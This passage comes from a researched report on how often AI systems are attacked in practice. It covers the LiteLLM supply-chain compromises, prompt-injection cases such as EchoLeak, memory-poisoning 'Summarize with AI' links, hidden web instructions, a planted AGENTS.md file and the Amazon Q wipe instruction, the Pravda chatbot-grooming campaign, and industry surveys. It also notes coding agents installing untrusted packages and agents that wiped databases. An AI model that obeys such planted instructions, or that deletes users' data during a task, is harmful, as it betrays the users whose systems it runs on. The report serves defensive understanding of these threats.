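BerriAI's own build system also kept many secrets in one place. Boost Security counted more than 230 that a single scanning job could access, including keys for dozens of AI services, cloud accounts, databases and software registries. The count is somewhat too high because the published list of names includes port numbers, regions and other settings that are not secret. BerriAI needed so many real keys largely because it has to test its library against every service the library supports.

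The stolen files contained relatively few keys for AI models. Kurmi found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, about 7 per cent of the list, compared with Amazon cloud keys from 320 and login tokens from 999. Most organisations on the list were exposed through Trivy, so these proportions describe build systems in general rather than LiteLLM's users.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After the March attack, BerriAI separated the stages of its build system, replaced its credentials and began signing its container images. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials. These measures would have made the attack much harder, because the attacker relied on a stolen long-lived credential and worked outside the normal release process.

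On 21 October 2026, however, LiteLLM's normal release process published a harmful version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" it. A signature can prove that a release came from the project's system, but this one could not protect users because an attacker controlled what that system built.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to May, when a BerriAI employee or contributor put the master key for an experimental agent platform in a public code repository. The team noticed the mistake and removed the file, but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used it to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of BerriAI's GitHub organisation. The platform's agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one gave far more access than that task required.

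With that access, the attacker obtained two engineers' tokens and changed where the release system fetched its code. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed the rule that week to speed up releases. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, and the attacker could use the tokens to act as both. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, but that doing so would have attracted more attention.

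The altered release reached public registries at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI froze it at 13:23 and BerriAI removed the container images by 14:20, so it was available for about 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI and up to 2 hours 40 minutes elsewhere. These times come from BerriAI's completed investigation, but its 40-minute figure for March came from a notice it issued while still investigating.

The October case is more direct evidence that attackers value access to AI models. The intruder explored BerriAI's other systems mainly to find keys for model providers. Such keys let a thief run expensive models at the owner's expense. Again, no model was attacked, even though the first system the intruder entered had been built to run agents.

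Another *Security Update* from LiteLLM (2026) describes a similar campaign, which the company Aikido Security discovered on 11 May 2026. Attackers published harmful versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of which was the official library for using Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads that library.

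### Borrowed names

An attacker who cannot steal a publishing credential can imitate a trusted product. PyPI says that most harmful packages on its registry are new ones that depend on people installing them by mistake, and that tampering with an established package is less common. Imitation is easier because it requires no break-in, but the attacker has to attract users who would otherwise find the real product.

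Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an unrelated developer had published an MCP server under Postmark's name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every email it sent to an address the developer controlled.

A review at installation would have found nothing wrong with the earlier versions. The theft did not depend on deceiving a model, because the agent asked the tool to send an email and the tool sent it along with a hidden copy. Koi established what the code did, but its estimate of about 300 affected organisations is much weaker, because it assumed that a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads represented organisations using the server. Postmark said that it had not published the package and had no connection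 with it.

Like many malicious agent skills, three cases from 2026 relied on familiar names. In May a fake OpenAI repository appeared on Hugging Face. In November a fake extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared in Cursor's marketplace, and in December fake MCP servers appeared on GitHub. Developers may therefore meet the same kind of deception whether they are looking for a model, an editor extension or a tool server, and each of the three sites has its own way of identifying publishers.

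An uploaded file can also endanger the registry before any user downloads it. In July 2026, for example, intruders entered Hugging Face through the site's processing of an uploaded dataset.

### Mechanism without frequency

Detailed case reports can establish how an attack worked and the order of events. PyPI records the time of an upload, GitHub records which account closed a warning, and an affected company can trace an intruder through its own systems. Where investigators have only part of this evidence, the sequence may have gaps, as it does in the steps linking Trivy to LiteLLM's publishing credential.

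Case reports cannot establish how often such attacks happen, because an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it. The March attackers were unusually easy to notice because their code crashed machines, they hinted at the attack on Telegram before the first public warning, and they left boasts on BerriAI's repositories. A thief who copied a few keys without doing any of this might have stayed undetected for months.

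Even with a complete record, analysts would have to agree on what counts as one incident. They could count TeamPCP's work in March as one campaign, as separate attacks on Trivy, Checkmarx, LiteLLM and Telnyx, or as an incident at every organisation that lost a credential. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how many comparable projects attackers left alone or failed to enter, and investigations of successful attacks do not collect that information.

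## Case reports of text planted for AI systems to read

The people who altered LiteLLM used ordinary harmful code and did not need to mislead a model. In other cases, the harmful part is text that an AI system reads and may act on. Reports of these cases differ in how much they establish. Some describe attacks that researchers carried out on real products, and others describe text that an outsider planted and someone later found. None of the cases below includes an investigation that traced harm to a victim, which would be stronger evidence.

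| Case | Who wrote the text | How far it is known to have got | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot | Researchers | Copilot leaked data in a demonstration | None |
| Faulty references in software documentation | Software vendors, apparently by mistake | Coding agents in real companies installed researchers' packages | None |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Businesses promoting themselves | The links circulated by email | Not measured |
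| Hidden instructions on web pages | Mostly pranksters and site owners, some criminals | Live web pages | None |
| Instruction file in a Downloads folder | Unknown | An agent tried to install malware, and monitoring software stopped it | None |
| Amazon Q coding extension | An intruder | An update delivered it to users, but it failed to run | None, according to Amazon |
| Pravda network | Pro-Kremlin publishers | Some chatbots cited its sites or repeated its claims | Unknown |

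### EchoLeak and other demonstrations

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's work by searching its emails and documents and giving a model the closest matches. Anyone who can email an employee can therefore add text to what Copilot searches. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker. Microsoft finished its patch in May and Aim Labs published the attack, which it named EchoLeak, on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

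The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that it got past several defences in turn, including a classifier meant to detect planted instructions and a filter that removed links. They call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that it worked on a product in daily use, not that criminals had used it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which had the three abilities of his "lethal trifecta".

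SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. Microsoft runs the service and holds its records, so it is best placed to know, but outsiders cannot check its statement. Theft through an assistant's permitted access is also hard to distinguish from normal use, and the flaw remained open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it.

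Some websites publish a text file that helps AI systems navigate the site's documentation. In a 2026 demonstration, researchers found that such files on 120 domains contained references that nobody had claimed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The researchers supplied packages that reported back when installed, and they received reports from inside other companies' networks. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, notes that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations.

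The agents trusted outdated or mistaken documentation from real vendors, so the researchers did not have to write any hostile instructions. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would probably not have flagged this documentation.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies had added a second request that visitors were unlikely to notice. In it, the companies asked the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or favour them in future recommendations.

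Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Microsoft reports "over 50" prompts in its summary but 50 in its detailed account. The companies were all real businesses, from more than a dozen industries including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools can generate the links, and their makers advertise them as a way to gain a presence in AI memory.

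These links differ from most indirect prompt injections because the assistant receives the text as its user's own message, not as part of a page it is reading, so marking outside content as untrusted would not help. The person who clicks is the one deceived, although anyone can read the whole request by inspecting the link before clicking.

Microsoft counted the prompts but did not measure how many people clicked on them or whether they changed the assistants' answers. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Planted notes influenced later tasks in several experiments on agent memory, so some effect is plausible, but nobody has shown that these companies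 gained any recommendations.

The figure of 31 companies is a minimum. Microsoft drew its sample from email, whereas most such buttons are probably on websites.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public web archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Software first looked for well-known phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

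Much of what remained was not criminal either. Google found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away. One website tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages tried to steal data, and others tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's machine. Google considered these attempts crude and attributed most of them to individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

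The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent a few pages or thousands. The search also missed most social media and any instruction that did not use the well-known phrases. A careful attacker would probably avoid those phrases.

A month earlier, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* had concluded from the company's monitoring data that attackers were already using the method in real attacks. It describes twelve cases on live websites, with aims that include making an agent buy a subscription, promoting a phishing site, getting a job applicant a high rating and suppressing criticism of a spa. Across all the data, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past AI content moderators (9.5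 per cent). The text was not hidden in 37.8 per cent of cases.

Unit 42 rated the severity of each attempt by what its author intended, because it had little information about which attempts succeeded. By that standard, a hidden instruction to delete a database is critical even if no agent has followed it. This partly explains why Unit 42 sounds more alarmed than Google about similar material. Unit 42's parent company also sells products that block pages containing such instructions.

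Unit 42's most prominent case, reported in December 2025, is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it, hidden in many different ways, evidently to evade detection. Unit 42 describes the case under a heading about the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use.

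Two other companies have reported planted text with clearer criminal aims. Forcepoint found ten sets of instructions whose purposes included financial fraud and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them. That effort suggests the attackers expected to make money, but it doesn't show that any agent paid them.

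These searches all examined web pages, so they could count planted text but could not show which agents had read it or what those agents did next.

### The file in the Downloads folder

A coding agent usually reads a file of standing instructions in the folder where it starts work. In May 2026, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra warned in *Beyond source code* that attackers exploit the files these agents trust. In October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a case on a real computer.

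Forever Security's software for monitoring AI agents stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from a file in the user's Downloads folder. Someone had written the file for OpenAI's Codex and disguised it as engineering notes.

This case is stronger evidence than the web searches because hostile text reached a working agent outside a laboratory and the agent tried to follow it. But the package never ran, so the case does not show completed harm. The evidence also comes from only one company and one machine.

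Nobody knows how the file got there. The full title of Forever Security's write-up says that attackers are dropping such files into the folder "from the web", and its researchers showed that this was possible by building a web page that saved one without the user's approval. But the customer's file may have arrived another way, such as in a download with something else.

The success rates in news reports come from tests that Forever Security ran after the discovery. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, gives the details:

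- Codex followed the attacker's file in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Most of these used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package, which the team ran only once, on an isolated virtual machine.
- Claude Code followed a different file in about 50 per cent of attempts. The researchers had written this one themselves, and its purpose was to obtain the user's login token.

The two rates are not a direct comparison of the products because the attacks differed, but the researchers did find Claude Code much harder to fool.

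Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so a company may be included in that figure even if only one employee does this. Cornelißen points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) that the report is partly advertising and that no independent party has checked its figures.

The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys an instruction file is working as intended. But operating systems require approval before running a program downloaded from the internet, and an agent could require approval before following a downloaded instruction file.

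### A harmful instruction in the Amazon Q update

In July 2025 an intruder altered Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside the editor Visual Studio Code, by adding an instruction to erase the user's files and cloud resources. This was a supply-chain attack, but it needed ordinary code only to deliver the planted instruction to the assistant.

*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces the break-in to a GitHub token with more access than it should have had. The intruder used the token to change the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. AWS found that the code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error. It concluded that the code had changed nothing in AWS services or customers' systems.

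In its first notice, as quoted by SC Media, AWS used milder wording, describing the intrusion as an attempt at "a potentially unapproved code modification". It said it had replaced the credentials, removed the unapproved code and released a new version. Amazon and the intruder both say the code did not work, but only the intruder says this was deliberate, telling the news site 404 Media that it was meant as a warning about Amazon's security. AWS's explanation is easier to check than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because existing installations still contained the faulty code.

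The case shows that an outsider could put an instruction into an official release of an AI product. The code failed before the assistant could act on the text, so the case doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed.

### The Pravda network

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda as a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network was aimed at AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing large amounts of text so that chatbots will learn or retrieve it.

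In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's report. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the chatbots echoed at least 207 false claims. A test of 15 stories could not have shown that, so the 207 probably refers to claims the network had published.

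Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, running each of 13 prompts four times per chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

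The choice of prompts had a large effect on the citations:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 written to match obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. When a chatbot searches for such a topic, a Pravda article may be among the few results. Most users are unlikely to ask such narrow questions, so they would seldom see the network's claims.

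Several things could explain the difference between 33 and 5 per cent. NewsGuard tested more chatbots and used different questions. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard's prompts were obscure, that it did not publish all of them or its scoring rules, and that it grouped answers repeating a claim with answers identifying it as disinformation. Without the missing prompts and scoring rules, outsiders cannot tell how much each difference contributed. The study by Alyukov and colleagues, which they call preliminary, is also limited because its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts on a single day.

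The study's results are good evidence that the chatbots rarely repeated Pravda's claims, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would affect answers to many kinds of question. An attacker might instead choose topics with few other sources, just as planted documents work best in a search collection with few correct ones. The researchers acknowledge that somebody can create a data void on purpose. Lawfare argues that some chatbot errors are an unintended result of false stories spreading widely online, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

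Neither study could establish whether Pravda's articles had changed a model through training. The chatbots could search the web, so a cited link shows only that a search found the page. A false answer without a link might come from training data, but the model might also have invented it. The difference between search and training matters because a company can remove a website from its search results immediately but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

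As of December 2026, no public report had confirmed a backdoor planted in a production model through web data. The Pravda network is the closest known case, but it spread false claims openly and used no trigger. The lack of a confirmed case offers limited reassurance, because leading developers rarely publish their training data, which prevents outsiders from searching it for planted documents.

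## Incident collections and practitioner surveys

Case reports cannot show how common attacks on AI systems are. Researchers have tried to find out by collecting incidents, surveying people who build AI systems, and adding questions about AI to annual studies of data breaches. Each method counts something different, and few of the resulting figures are counts of attacks on AI systems.

### Attackers who don't compute gradients

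*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known argument that researchers were studying the wrong attacks. It compared published research with what companies saw in practice and presented three case studies. The team included people from Meta and two security companies. A gradient measures how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker who has it can calculate a small alteration that makes a classifier wrong, and researchers usually produced altered images this way.

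Facebook's defence against spam had four layers. The first three looked for automated activity, for fake or stolen accounts, and for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. The last was a classifier that read a post and blocked or allowed it. Research papers mostly modelled the defence as this kind of classifier alone. Many published attacks send a model hundreds of slightly different inputs and learn from its answers, but the layer that detected automation would have stopped anyone who did this quickly. A blocked spammer also could not tell which layer was responsible.

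In another case study, the researchers looked for altered inputs in the records of a commercial phishing detector that examined images of web pages. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been designed to confuse it. These pages had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, altered company names and similar changes, some of which phishers had used for decades. None of these changes required computing gradients, although it is impossible to prove from a finished page how it was designed. The sample would also have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have given it a confident score instead of marking it as uncertain.

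The remaining case study was a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded every time. The two winners sent the detectors 320 queries, while the team in fourth place sent 9,982. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack takes, but the winners needed great expertise in web pages and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The person in third place used 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The number of days is also an imperfect measure of effort, because the winners spent part of the time waiting to see how others did.

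Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89 per cent experimented only on neural networks, and 63 per cent used images. Only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers were known to be active, and only 20 per cent included an experiment on a real system.

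Later evidence mostly supports the claim in the title, partly for reasons that did not exist in 2022. Attackers can now instruct a language model in ordinary words, as most of the planted text found on web pages did. The intruders who altered LiteLLM stole credentials without having to manipulate a model. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI services the company set up to observe attackers. Attackers arrived almost at once, exploited published software flaws, sometimes within a day of publication, and tried to run their own models and agents on the exposed servers. But decoys that are open to the internet attract this sort of attack, and they would not show how often anyone plants text in an email or poisons training data.

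The claim also depended on cost, which may have changed. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not calculating an altered input. AI models can now do much of that programming, so this reason for ignoring the attacks is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2022. It is not known whether criminals have taken advantage of this.

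### A collection of 32 incidents

Published accounts of attacks often leave out the company's name and most details of its AI system, which makes it hard to work out what the attacker wanted. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines earlier reports with newly collected ones, some of them anonymous, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. It analyses the attackers' targets and goals, what caused each incident, and what might have prevented it.

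Many of the incidents resulted from a failure to apply established security and privacy practices. For attacks aimed directly at an AI model, the team thought access control might have helped, but it found little research on good practice in such cases.

The collection is too small and too selective to show what share of all attacks have these causes. Neglect of ordinary security is also easier to confirm after an incident than manipulation of a model. An investigator can confirm that a server had no password, but may never learn why a classifier gave a wrong answer. The finding is still useful because it agrees with the LiteLLM investigations and with several of the measurements of public MCP servers, which used quite different methods.

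### What practitioners had met and what they feared

Anonymous surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish. In an early attempt, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They concluded that the organisations lacked the tools to detect attacks on machine learning or respond to them. The organisations' largest concern was data poisoning.

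Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about their own experience of security incidents. About two-thirds were machine-learning engineers, researchers or data scientists, and most worked for organisations in Europe or the United States. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random.

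Twenty-four of the 139 (17.3 per cent) said they had seen somebody get round an AI system or process at work. Their descriptions reduce that number considerably:

| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
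| Too little to classify | 9 |

Even some of the five reported cases are doubtful. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In a third, users of a job-search system sent it spam to improve their chances. The last two were reports of poisoning, one of which was vague. The other is the clearest attack in the survey, and insiders carried it out. An organisation's partner employed people to label training data, and some of them delayed or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

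These results make a forecast from the research company Gartner look badly wrong. As Apruzzese and colleagues note, Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022 about 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or altered inputs.

The survey also asked respondents what they feared, starting with an open question that named no attacks. Grosse and colleagues sorted the answers by topic and counted 52 mentions of data security, privacy or sharing, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning came up seven times. Only 17.2 per cent of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely.

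Respondents' level of concern is in any case a poor measure of how often attacks occur. Those who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried by them, so a better-informed sample would have reported more concern without having suffered more attacks. The questionnaire also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents took it less seriously than the real ones, but some still rated it highly relevant.

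### What outsiders could reach

A later survey, conducted in 2023, asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems outsiders could reach, rather than asking them to recognise attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers with the assumptions in published research. About three-quarters of the respondents' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America.

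Research on poisoning had assumed that attackers have extensive access to training data. In a set of 16 papers, 13 studied attackers who could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and the other three studied attackers who could alter even more. But 71.6 per cent of the practitioners surveyed said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6 per cent said it was public. An attacker can still tamper with closed training data indirectly, because at least 42 per cent of the respondents who kept theirs closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it first.

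A similar mismatch appeared in the number of queries an outsider could send to a model. The table compares respondents with papers on black-box evasion, in which the attacker alters an input without seeing inside the model, and model stealing, in which the attacker copies a model by studying its answers. The paper columns show how many queries the published attacks needed.

| Queries | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Respondents allowing this many |
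|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1 per cent did not answer. Most organisations that allowed queries set either a very low limit or no limit, whereas most of the attacks needed an intermediate number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers had been too generous to the attacker. This describes the papers fairly, but an organisation with no limit is exposed to every attack in the table. About 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

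Their criticism of poisoning research is also dated. Souly and colleagues later created a backdoor by poisoning far less than 0.01 per cent of a language model's training data, so a developer can't assume that a small share of public data is harmless. But over half of the respondents worked with data that had at most 1,000 features per example, such as the columns in a table, so results from language models may not apply to them.

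The survey gives more reason to worry about suppliers than about direct tampering. Of the respondents, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned somebody else's model and 88.8 per cent used open-source code. Only 4.7 per cent gave outsiders access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, which an attacker would need to plant a backdoor directly and then trigger it.

These answers cover only access that the respondents knew about. The researchers also left out people who worked only with ready-made services such as ChatGPT. The survey therefore provides little information about companies that rent a model and connect it to email, documents and tools, even though these connected systems are the most exposed to indirect prompt injection.

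### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities in AI systems. The survey, conducted in late 2025, used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons.

The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. Assuming governments and companies took practical precautions, the average estimate was still at least 5 per cent for every risk, including security vulnerabilities. The five risks that the experts rated most severe included the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, a separate category, but not vulnerabilities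 in AI systems.

Saeri and colleagues state that these forecasts represent beliefs, not measured frequencies. None of the incidents described so far came close to the study's definition of a catastrophe, so past incidents can't show whether 5 per cent is too high or too low. Several rounds of discussion can correct a misunderstanding, but they do not produce new observations. If most of the experts had learned about attacks from the same papers and news stories, their agreement would partly reflect that shared reading.

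Many of the experts also co-authored the paper. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or the analysis. The study is most useful for deciding what to investigate. For example, the experts considered finance and insurance highly exposed to security flaws in AI systems, and incident data could later confirm or contradict this judgment.

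### Public databases

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define an AI security incident as one that involves an AI system and results from an attack. They compare nine collections, using counts updated to 25 June 2025. Four of the nine show how much the totals depend on each collection's inclusion criteria.

| Collection | Entries | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's incident monitor | Over 4,500 | Harms of many kinds connected with AI, with or without an attacker |
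| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | The same broad range |
| Collection by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Security and other incidents, some from anonymous reports |
| MITRE's ATLAS case studies | 31 | Mainly security cases, including attacks made with AI |

The counts are nearly 18 months old, but only the contrast in scale matters here. None of the four collections contains only attacks on AI systems, and the largest ones are large because their definitions are broad. For example, the OECD entry *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) covers more than 5,000 web applications that people had built with AI coding tools and left open to the public, though nobody had attacked an AI system. Accidents also add to such totals. The trade publication Channel Dive reports at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live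 systems. It quotes Sanjeev Sharma of StackGen, who compares such incidents to interns accidentally deleting email databases.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These numbers are probably too low, because a journalist describing an attack would seldom use either phrase. The 1,600 figure counts reports, and several reports can describe one incident, so it isn't directly comparable to the later count of just over 1,000 entries.

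These collections cannot be used to calculate attack rates, because nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how many attacks failed. A rising number of entries could reflect more attacks, more AI systems or more press coverage. Five of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared depend on public material such as news and research papers.

Draft standards for reporting AI incidents build on an OECD list of 29 fields, including who suffered harm and how. None of the fields covers the attacker or the weakness they exploited, so someone reading such an entry later might not be able to tell an attack from an accident.

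The OECD, MITRE and the Responsible AI Collaborative (the non-profit that runs the AI Incident Database) do not sell security products, but some of the incidents they record come from security companies. Sean McGregor, one of the people who compared the collections, works for the Collaborative.

### Breach reports from 2026

Security companies' yearly reports on data breaches do have denominators. Three of the main reports in 2026 come from IBM (2026), Verizon (announced in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026) and Mandiant (*M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition*, 2026).

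| Report | Denominator | What its AI figures or findings concern | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | Attacks on AI and, separately, attacks made with AI | Sells security software and consulting |
| Verizon | Over 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from 2025 | Attackers' and employees' use of AI | Sells security services |
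| Mandiant | Targeted attacks that it investigated in 2025 | Attackers' use of AI | Sells investigations and belongs to Google |

Only IBM gives a figure for attacks on AI systems. More than 20 per cent of the 602 organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13 per cent in IBM (2025). The study covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the figure does not apply to companies in general. The Ponemon Institute carried out the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the research was based on interviews, so the share depends partly on what people at each organisation considered an attack on AI. The increase from 13 per cent might also reflect wider use of AI.

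The most common causes were weaknesses in the surrounding systems. Compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and badly configured cloud services each accounted for 27 per cent. If 20 per cent of the 602 organisations had such a breach, each of these causes represents only about 33 organisations. The previous year's result was similar. Supply-chain compromises, a category that included applications, APIs and plug-ins, were the most common cause that year, at 30 per cent, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

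Joos (2026) reports IBM's finding that 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls. The figure lacks a comparison with companies that had no such breach. If 92% of those companies also lacked basic controls, the lack would not explain who was attacked. Whether a company's model was open-source or proprietary made almost no difference.

The cost figures that Joos reports show how easily the definition shifts within one study. Incidents "involving AI" cost an average of $5.33 million, those without AI $4.70 million, and all breaches $4.99 million. If these are simple averages over the same breaches, the share that involved AI is

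(4.99 − 4.70) ÷ (5.33 − 4.70) ≈ 46%

That is more than twice the share that targeted AI models or applications, so "involving AI" must be a broader category that probably includes attacks made with AI.

Verizon's report has a far larger base, but its published findings on AI concern other matters, such as criminals using AI to exploit flaws faster and employees using AI tools that their company has not approved. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic supplied some of the report's results, which also concern attackers' use of AI. In the report, 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI, but the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) wrongly attributes that share to AI-assisted attacks. According to TechNadu, the data on how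 attackers got in cover 19,905 breaches, excluding errors and misuse by insiders.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures. This judgement carries some weight because Mandiant sells protection and would gain from a more alarming one, although its owner, Google, also sells AI. However, the judgement mainly concerns attackers' use of AI, and Mandiant might record a break-in through an AI gateway simply as an exploited software flaw.

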